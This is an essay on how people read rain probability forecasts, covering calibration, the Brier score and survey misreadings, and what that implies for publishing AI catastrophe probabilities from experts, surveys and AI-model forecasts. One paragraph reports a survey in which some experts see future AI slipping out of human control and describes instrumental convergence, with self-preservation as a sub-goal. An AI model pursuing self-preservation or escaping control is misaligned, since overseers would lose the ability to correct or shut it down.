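# Publicizing AI risk numbers: lessons from how people read rain and hurricane forecasts

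## What a chance of rain means and how it is checked

The probability of precipitation (PoP) is the chance, given as a percentage in a weather forecast, that rain or snow will fall at a place during a stated period. The US National Weather Service has included it in public forecasts across the country since 1965, and most Americans now see it daily. Since then, meteorologists have checked the percentages against rain gauges, and psychologists have asked members of the public what they think the percentages mean. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish percentages and dates too, and rain forecasts are a good way to see what happens once a probability becomes part of the daily news.

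### One day, one percentage

The forecast "30% chance of rain tomorrow" is a single-event probability, meaning that it applies to one event and is given without a class of similar cases. Tomorrow it will either rain or not, so to make sense of the number, listeners have to supply the set of cases that the 30% is a percentage of. This set is called the reference class.

When a percentage doesn't specify what it is a percentage of, people assume the wrong thing more easily than experts expect. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients who took the drug would have a problem, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.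 The psychiatrist discovered the misunderstanding only after switching to "three to five out of every 10 people", seeing patients relax, and starting to wonder what they had understood before.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain, they mean that on three out of ten days with conditions like today's, measurable rain falls the next day, so it may well stay dry. *What does a percent chance of rain mean?* (Ackerman and Martin, 2024) likewise explains that a 40% forecast means four out of ten days with exactly today's atmosphere bring rain on the following day. Surveys have found many people who instead take the 30% as a share of the day or region, and so believe that rain is certain at some time or place.

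No two days are exactly alike, so "days like tomorrow" is an idealization, and much of that class now consists of computer simulations. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) describes how forecasters run many simulations of the coming weather, each with slightly different settings, such as wind strength, and take the probability mainly from the share of runs that produce rain.

### Certainty times coverage

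The official US definition of a chance of rain is narrower than the everyday meaning. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote a Weather Service office that defines it as the likelihood of "a measurable amount of liquid precipitation" during a specified period "at any given point in the forecast area". Measurable means at least 0.01 inch. According to NC State's explainer *What does chance of rain actually mean*, that is the least a standard gauge can register, and a day with only a trace of rain, enough to wet the ground, counts as dry. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) notes that the period is typically twelve hours at the Louisville forecast office. A "point" is a single spot, such as the reader's garden.

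To arrive at the number, a forecaster multiplies two others:

PoP = C × A

The probability of precipitation (PoP) is C × A, where C is the forecaster's confidence that rain will fall somewhere in the area and A is the share of the area that will get wet if it does. The National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* gives the example of a forecaster who is 80% sure that showers will develop but expects them to reach only half the county, so PoP = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the public hears "a 40% chance of rain". The public hears the same forecast when another forecaster thinks a broad band of rain is 40% likely to arrive and would soak the whole county, because 0.4 × 1.0 is also 0.4.

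Counting gauge readings shows why the multiplication works. Ten gauges spread around the county would give 1,000 readings over 100 days like the one with the showers. Rain would come on 80 of those days and wet five gauges each time, which makes 400 wet readings. With the broad band, rain would come on 40 days and wet all ten gauges, which also makes 400. In either case, a person standing beside any one gauge should expect rain on about 40 of the 100 days, provided the showers are equally likely to hit every part of the county. But the published figure is 40% in both cases, so it doesn't show that the chance of rain *somewhere* in the county is 80% on the showery days and 40% on the others.

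The same count explains why two official statements that seem to conflict are both right. The National Weather Service warns readers that a 40% forecast does not mean rain over 40% of the area. Schaefer and Livingston (1988), in *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?*, a note for the Service's own forecasters, prove that PoP equals the *expected* coverage. On any one day with a 40% forecast, rain might cover none of the area, half of it or all of it, but the average coverage over many such days is 40%.

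Meteorologists have never quite settled on what a chance of rain means. Schaefer and Livingston quote a mathematician who, in 1968, asked colleagues versed in probability what the government's rain percentages meant, and too often got the answer "nothing". *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports on a 1970s questionnaire sent to almost 700 Weather Service forecasters. Only 40.1% preferred the official definition, while 35.6% preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area and 14.5% preferred the share of the area expected to get rain. Some admitted to using their own definition when they wrote the forecast.

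After four decades of practice, forecasters still disagreed about what probability of precipitation (PoP) means. When Stewart, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Through the Eyes of the Experts*, surveyed 188 meteorologists and broadcasters, the respondents gave a variety of definitions and were highly confident in them. Some 43% saw little or no consistency in how the profession defined PoP, and 8% thought it had used the term consistently. Stewart and colleagues attribute the differences to how forecasters produce and use the number. Forecasters derive it differently from the statistical output of weather models. They divide a twelve-hour probability into shorter periods, although the chance of rain in a single hour is usually lower than the chance over twelve. They also apply a figure for one point to a whole warning area.

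People disagree partly because they want to know different things. The organizer of a picnic on one field needs the 40%, while a road crew that has to cover the county needs the 80%. Finer maps reduce the problem because coverage hardly matters over a small area. By 2007, clicking on the Louisville office's map gave a number for a square five kilometers across. In Marsh's example, the number was 20% at Bowling Green, 41% at Louisville and 43% at Lexington.

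### From odds to broadcasts

Historians used to trace probability forecasting to W. E. Cooke's work in 1906, but Murphy (1998), in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts*, found odds and probabilities in forecasts more than 200 years old. In 1920, the Weather Bureau (now the Weather Service) office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued percentage forecasts for the Pecos Valley.

The Roswell example comes from Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a report on a trial at the Bureau's Philadelphia office in the 1960s. Stallard also gives the working forecaster's case for numbers. Forecasters could not always predict rain correctly, so they softened their wording, but some wrote "chance" when they meant 50% and others when they meant less than 20%. At other times, to avoid criticism, forecasters dropped the qualifiers and announced "rain" or "no rain" with a certainty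 they did not have.

According to Winkler and Murphy, the Travelers Weather Service, a private forecaster, began issuing rain probabilities to the public in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and the Bureau followed in Los Angeles in 1956, San Francisco in 1957 and nationwide in 1965. Dutch forecasters adopted them in 1975 and German ones in the late 1980s, according to Gigerenzer and colleagues, who found none in the Greek mass media in 2002.

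Rain remained a special case even in the United States. In the National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006), an expert committee complained that most public forecasts still carried little or no useful information about uncertainty. The committee described the Weather Service's main public forecasting system as deterministic, meaning that it gave a single value for each item except the probability of precipitation (PoP).

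### Checking the percentages

A single 30% forecast can't be proved wrong, whether or not it rains. As the NC State explainer points out, rain after a 10% forecast means the day was one of the 10% that turn out wet. Only a 0% forecast followed by rain is plainly wrong (or, by the same logic, a 100% forecast followed by a dry day). Forecasters therefore gather every occasion on which they gave a 30% chance and count how many were wet. If about 30% were, and forecasts of 10%, 20% and so on match their outcomes in the same way, the forecasts are well calibrated.

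The Philadelphia staff did this count from February 1963 to January 1965, just before the nationwide launch. For the period 12 to 24 hours ahead they had 1,462 forecasts to compare with the gauge at the city's airport:

| Forecast chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Times it rained | Share that were wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% (average 2%) | 781 | 22 | 3% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
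| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| over 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |

(The halves appear because Stallard split the forecasts of 15% and 25% between the neighboring rows.) This is very good, and the forecasters did it by judgment, without a formula for turning weather charts into percentages. They were a little overconfident at the top of the scale. Some rows contain few forecasts. There were only 23 at 50%, so one more wet day would move that result by about four points.

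Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, though. It rained in 18% of those periods, so a forecaster who said "18%" every time would have matched the record perfectly without helping anyone tell when rain was more likely. Forecasters also need to distinguish wet periods from dry ones, an ability meteorologists call resolution.

The usual yardstick for both at once came from the Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters judged by arbitrary scores would start "playing the system", and proposed a score that leaves them no reason to. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if it rained or 0 if it stayed dry, and square the result. Then average over all the forecasts. A perfect record scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. (Brier counted the errors for "rain" and for "no rain" separately,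 so the original scale runs to 2. The Bureau was soon using the halved version.)

Here are five invented days. The last column belongs to a forecaster who had the same hunches but rounded them to a flat yes or no:

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error after rounding to 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | rain | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | rain | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | 0 |
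| 3 | 30% | dry | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 30% | rain | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | dry | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.138** | **0.200** |

The forecaster who rounds scores better on four of the days but worse overall, because the score penalizes a confident miss so heavily. Someone who said 60% every day, which is how often it rained over the five days, would score 0.24.

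Forecasters also can't expect a better (lower) score from announcing a chance they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and announces f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when f equals p. If the forecaster believes the chance is 30%, announcing 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, announcing 50% gives 0.25, and announcing 0% gives 0.30.

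Scored this way, the early public forecasts were skillful for a day or so, and then their skill dropped quickly. Stallard compared Philadelphia's scores with those of an imaginary forecaster who always quoted the local long-run frequency of rain. The real forecasters' score was 41% better at 12 to 24 hours ahead, 33% better at 24 to 36 hours, and 5% better at 36 to 48. At the shortest range, nearly all of the remaining error came from failing to separate wet periods from dry ones, and almost none from poor calibration. Dickey (1967), in *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, found a similar decline in the first full year of public forecasts in the western states. The median of 43 stations beat the long-run frequency by 44% for "today", 18% for "tonight" and 8% for "tomorrow", and one station in ten did worse than the long-run frequency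 for "tomorrow". Forecast percentages can stay roughly calibrated at ranges where they barely distinguish one day from the next.

Forecasters' accuracy also depends on which definition of rain probability they use. In the winter of 1972–73, Winkler and Murphy had fourteen St. Louis forecasters give several kinds of probability at once for an area with twenty gauges. Their figures for the average point, which is the official PoP and the only kind the Service had been scoring them on, came within 0.002 of the observed frequency. Their figures for rain anywhere in the area averaged 24%, but rain fell somewhere in the area 33% of the time. On 59 of 771 occasions, they rated rain somewhere in the area as less likely than rain at one particular gauge inside it, which is impossible.

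Commercial forecasts have a more mixed record than official ones. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the television network's forecasts at 42 US locations over 14 months. Its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% matched how often it rained fairly well, but those below 30% or above 90% did not. Overall, the network tended to overstate the chance of rain, especially in the warm months.

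Such findings are possible because there are so many forecasts to check. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) used almost 13 million rain probabilities from only two years and three providers. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) described meteorology as unique for its very large sets of closely evaluated probability forecasts.

There are two kinds of AI risk numbers. One is a published probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction. The other is a published forecast of the year, or range of years, in which AI will reach a stated level of advanced ability. Unlike a chance of rain, neither can draw on a long record of similar cases or be checked against a standard measurement such as a rain gauge reading. If the public heard these numbers as regularly as the chance of rain, would people understand and trust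 them, or would they become more apathetic, less trusting or less ready to act?

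## How AI risk numbers are made and published

A chance of rain comes from a routine process, with one agency, one official definition and a rain gauge to check it against. AI risk numbers have no such process. Some are one person's opinion, and others are the median answer in a survey. Since September 2026, one research group has also published weekly numbers that AI models work out themselves. AI risk numbers also refer to different events and deadlines, which headlines can easily leave out.

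### One person's number

The best-known numbers come from individuals. People call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's own probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and the exact event varies with the speaker. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. The economics columnist Harford (2026) reported in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Harford suggests half-jokingly that people make the number up because the real question has too many parts to keep in mind.

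A p(doom) in a post or an interview rarely comes with an explanation of how the person reached it, so the audience can't tell whether it took a year of study or ten seconds. But a percentage based on judgment alone can still be useful. The Philadelphia rain forecasters of the 1960s also arrived at their percentages by judgment, and measurements from the airport rain gauge supported them. They had the advantage of learning within a day or two whether it had rained.

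Without that feedback, nothing makes the estimates converge. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people came across odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher in September 2026. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two well-known computer scientists whose estimates are even further apart. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

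To find out what drives the disagreement, Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that people control and one that saw future AI as an agent that might slip out of control. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with the basic concepts. But worry could just as well lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the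 safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship program.

### Thousands of researchers

Surveys collect many people's opinions instead of one. In the largest, the research organization AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Half of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, at 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 became variations on "researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity". They left out disempowerment, which humanity could survive, and presented the median answer as a shared opinion. The headlines could also have used a more alarming result, since roughly 40% of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance, according to Field's summary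 of the survey.

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions. For some of them, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform a human at every task, and Dietterich objected that not every researcher takes this for granted. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored the invitation because it came from strangers. She suspects that people with less email, or a stronger wish to be heard, were more likely to reply. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

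Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answers that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern. That is a good reason to run the survey, and it doesn't conflict with Dietterich's main complaint that few respondents carried out any careful risk analysis. The 5% is a decent measure of what researchers who answer surveys say about the risk, but a much weaker measure of the risk itself.

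Researchers' answers also depend on the form of the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey that used two versions of a question about when AI would reach various milestones. In one version, respondents named the year by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. In the other, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Someone who names a year 25 years away as the 50% point should also give a 50% chance for the next 25 years. But the answers differed between the two versions on every prediction question, as they had in the pilot studies.

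The organizers averaged the answers to the two wordings, which is reasonable because neither wording is the correct one. Any date for human-level AI published from this survey is therefore an average of two sets of answers that disagreed, and a survey that used only one wording would have produced a different date from equally informed people.

### A panel with scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and improve forecasts, runs a standing panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In successive waves, it asks new questions of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and members of the public. The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and covered catastrophe.

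The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The expert panel's median estimate (the middle answer when all are ranked by size) of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

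The panelists also estimated the risk under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For 2050, the median expert gave 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimates were 0.08% and 1%, a gap of more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

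The threshold for harm affects the estimate more than the scenario does. The same panel estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts in this survey therefore gave both 2% and 62% as chances of serious harm from AI by 2050.

Other researchers set the threshold for "catastrophic" somewhere in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts, run over three rounds, which defined a catastrophic outcome as roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030. The panel's estimate for the same year was only 0.3%, but much of the gap probably comes from the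 definitions, because a $100 billion loss is a very different event from the death of 800 million people.

### A weekly number from AI models

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. According to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), it uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with only one allowed from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

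The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes weekly forecasts in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the main sources. The Institute publishes each model's forecast and the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the midpoint between the middle two.

The launch values date from September 10. Here they are beside the expert panel's, for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

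| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

AIRO's figure for the coming twelve months was 0.01%. The models' estimates for 2050 and 2100 were higher than the human experts' estimates for a world of rapid progress, even though nobody had told the models to assume rapid progress. When each model assumed that AI abilities would grow faster than it expected over the next six months, in the top quarter of its own range, its estimate for 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. The same increase would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

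The 6% figure is the median of four forecasts for 2050, which ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The two middle forecasts must average 6%, and neither can exceed 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5's estimate was at most a third of the next lowest. Fable 5.1, which comes from the same company as Opus 5, was among the three. If the Institute had published the mean instead, the figure would have been 5.25%.

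The choice of models will matter more over time, because the four places go to the top scorers on a capability index and a new release can push out an older model. If a model like GPT-6 Astra replaced one like Opus 5, the published risk would rise even in a week when nothing had happened in the world. Readers therefore have to know which models produced the weekly number to interpret a change in it.

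The Institute argues that the models can be trusted because one of them matched the superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the Institute's own forecasting test. This is evidence of skill, but the test can score only questions whose answers are already known, so it can't score forecasts of a catastrophe in 2050.

### One in thirty million

The most dramatic evidence that a risk number depends on the method used to produce it comes from the Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the tournament paid superforecasters and experts on nuclear weapons, disease, AI and other threats to make forecasts and persuade each other. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

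For comparison, the organizers recruited several hundred members of the public online. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described the result in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. At first the public gave answers much like the specialists', with 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The organizers then showed them a list of eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, a 600,000-fold drop in the AI estimate.

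The people who gave the lower estimates answered in odds instead of percentages, but by Karger's account they also saw a list of example probabilities, so the result can't separate the two effects. Readers of the tournament report have often attributed the difference to the odds, which may well lead people to think of smaller chances. A follow-up points to the examples instead. When the organizers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", so their number depended on what was on the list.

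The original 2% may be no more reliable. Karger describes a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and extinction. When asked whether she meant there was no chance of it, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." If an optimist can give 15%, some of the percentages people give for extinction express only a vague judgment, such as "unlikely".

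Whether experts are as easily swayed is still unclear. In 2024 Karger said that the Institute hadn't yet tried the test on them or on the superforecasters. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that introduced the tournament's results, an Institute employee guessed that both groups' estimates would change less, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that the public's estimates had changed by almost six orders of magnitude. An effect a thousand times weaker would still cut an expert's estimate several hundredfold.

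Risk estimates also depend on the deadline. In a later project, the Institute had 22 people debate AI risk at length, partly expecting that careful argument would narrow the gap. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including a population collapse, the worried group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%, so much of the disagreement was over when things would go wrong.

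### Forecasts without a gauge

Rain forecasters can count past cases, but AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, and publishing a risk number more often doesn't create such cases. The 1,462 Philadelphia forecasts each covered a separate period, which turned out wet or dry. AIRO will produce about 52 forecasts a year of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, and all of them will be checked against the same outcome.

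Even if 2050 passes safely, the result will barely help show which forecast was better. The expert panel will have given that outcome a 98% chance and AIRO a 94% chance, so the evidence will favor the panel by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1.

AIRO's use of several models is also less similar to a modern rain forecast's many simulations than it appears. Rain forecasters count the simulations that produce rain, whereas AIRO takes the median of four probabilities, one from each model. Even if all four models gave 6%, their agreement would not make 6% a frequency.

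Without a record, a number is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a very small probability is really giving the probability on the condition that the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

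AIRO's estimate of the risk over the next twelve months is 0.01%. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the reasoning behind it is sound, and that the true risk is 1% if it isn't. (The 99% and 1% are invented.) The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.02%. In this example, a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong doubles the estimate. Rain forecasters rarely need to worry about this, because they can soon detect a flawed method by comparing their forecasts with gauge readings.

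Engineers in other fields estimate the risk of unprecedented accidents by breaking them into steps and putting a number on each. AI researchers are still working out how to do this. For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed five research traditions and held a workshop with 22 experts, which produced an agenda of open questions.

Forecasters can at least check their shorter-term forecasts about AI, which have mostly predicted too little progress. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting rapid progress, reported that AI had improved at programming faster than the group had expected over the previous three to five months, but its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. The group's published timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability) rest partly on a measured trend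 in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and partly on a judgment of how long those tasks must get before AI can take over programming. One of the forecasters, impressed by a single new model, cut the required length from tasks that take people three years to tasks that take one.

If the LEAP experts are right that catastrophe is about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, then forecasters who underestimate the pace of progress are, by their own reasoning, probably underestimating the risk too.

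Even short questions can be awkward to settle. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

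Short-run questions may not show whose long-range numbers to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. In the later project with 22 people, the organizers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. The best one they found could be expected to close about one point of a 25-point gap.

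## What people think the percentage refers to

To act sensibly on a probability, people have to know what it is a probability of. Across surveys, the share of the public who choose the meaning meteorologists intend for a rain percentage ranges from under a fifth to about two-thirds. Some of that variation comes from differences between the people surveyed, and some from how the questions were worded.

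### Which event?

By the late 1970s some US meteorologists wanted to drop percentages from public forecasts, because surveys had found that most people couldn't say what the percentages meant. *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) pointed out two gaps in those surveys. Nobody had checked whether people understood older forecasts, such as "rain is likely", any better, or separated confusion about the number from confusion about the event it refers to.

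In May 1979, 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students who had answered an advertisement in the campus newspaper, filled out a questionnaire. One question offered four meanings for a 30% rain forecast. Only 39% chose the official one, a 30% chance of measurable rain at any one point, "for example, at your house". Another 56% chose a 30% chance of rain *somewhere* in the area. Four people thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area.

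Respondents did much better on the number itself. Ninety percent recognized an 80% forecast as an 80% chance of rain (or, on half the questionnaires, a 20% chance of no rain). For a 20% forecast, 65% picked the right odds, 8 to 2 against. Most of the others thought it would rain on *exactly* two out of ten such occasions, which is almost right. People understood the verbal forecast no better than the percentage, and only 28% gave the official meaning of "precipitation is likely today". Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understood the percentages but misunderstood the event, so dropping the percentages would not help.

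A sample of 79 people in a college town doesn't represent the public, but in trial runs of the questionnaire in four other towns, 43% of 236 people also chose an answer that tied the percentage to area. The mistake is understandable, since Weather Service forecasters were about as divided over the definition when Winkler and Murphy questioned them in the same decade.

### A percentage of what?

Gigerenzer and colleagues thought that the trouble went beyond the event. In the fall of 2002 they approached 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, and asked which of three statements best fitted "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow":

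- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

The third meaning, "days", is the intended one. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of the people in each European city did, and the most common choice there was "30% of the time". Picking at random would give "days" a third of the time, so the Europeans did no better than guessing. In all four European cities, people also most often picked "days" as the least appropriate meaning, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

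The region and time readings both turn a forecast that leaves room for a dry day into a promise of rain.

When people explained the forecast in their own words, most repeated the number in another form, but several in New York and Berlin took it to mean that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin pictured 100 clouds, 30 of them black, and a woman in Athens said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

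Gigerenzer and colleagues had expected people to understand rain percentages better with practice. But understanding didn't rise steadily with the number of years a country had used them, and only New York fitted the prediction. For individuals, the share of their life spent in reach of such forecasts correlated only weakly with choosing "days" (r = 0.2), accounting for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Even that small effect is hard to attribute to exposure, because the most exposed people also tended to be younger and to live in particular countries. Repetition alone seems to teach people very little about what a percentage refers to, so publishing an AI risk number every week may not make its meaning clearer over time.

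Official explanations hadn't helped much either. The Dutch weather institute's website said the percentage measured the meteorologist's certainty, but its table matched 10–30% with "almost nowhere" and 30–70% with "in some places". The website of Sirmione, a town on Lake Garda, warned visitors that 70% was not a share of the time or the region. It then defined the figure as the chance of rain somewhere in the region, which Murphy and colleagues had marked as a wrong answer.

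The two research teams also disagreed about what a rain percentage describes. Murphy and Winkler had defined it by a bet: a forecaster who says 30% would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. Defined this way, the percentage applies to a single day and needs no class of similar days. Gigerenzer and colleagues objected that forecasters are scored on whole classes of days, and that listeners will supply their own class if the forecaster doesn't give one. They proposed adding a sentence to the forecast saying that it rains "in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction". The dispute hardly matters for rain, since a forecaster can give both the event and the class, but it matters a good deal for AI, where there is no class to give.

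### Attempts to correct the misreading

Later surveys confirmed that many people get the question wrong. Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008) asked members of the US public about a 60% chance of rain in two differently worded questions. According to *Not as gloomy as we thought*, 29% chose the correct answer to one, "days like tomorrow", and 19% chose the correct answer to the other, rain "at any one particular point". Only 7% got both right. If the two answers were unrelated, between 5% and 6% (0.29 × 0.19) would have got both right by chance. Getting one question right therefore had very little to do with getting the other right, which is odd if both measure the same understanding.

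A University of Washington summary describes three experiments in which Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols (2009) tested more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest. They asked the students how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the area, rather than what the percentage meant. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and 43% of the students in the first experiment gave it both times. The students who answered wrongly were more likely to say they would wear a hooded jacket or carry an umbrella, so the error also showed up in what they planned to do.

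The first experiment also added pictures to the forecast, such as pie charts and bar graphs. In the last experiment, some students saw the usual chance of rain, some saw it above a pie chart, and others saw it together with the chance of *no* rain. This time 52% of students answered correctly. Those who had read the chance of no rain were significantly less likely to make a mistake, and about 64% of them were right, though there were only 33 students in that group. Joslyn's explanation is that keeping several possible outcomes in mind takes effort, so some people settle on one and treat it as certain. Stating a 70% chance of a dry day makes this harder.

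Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, blamed the confusion on two things: the missing reference class and the several meanings a percentage can have. They tested a remedy for each on 1,337 people in the UK and the US. Two years later they conceded that such remedies, including their own, had helped only slightly at best.

Many Germans still misread rain forecasts after another decade and a half. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, report a January 2017 survey of 1,004 people chosen to represent the German public. Only 23% picked the right meaning of a 30% forecast, and 47% thought it meant rain in 30% of the area. Among 144 German weather service staff with training in meteorology or a related field who were asked the same question, 21% also chose the area.

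### Was the question at fault?

Juanchich and Sirota then proposed a different explanation. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, they suggested that people rejected the correct answer because it was badly written. "It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" is harder to picture than rain over a third of a map. People tend to judge statements that are easy to read and imagine as more likely to be true, an effect psychologists call fluency.

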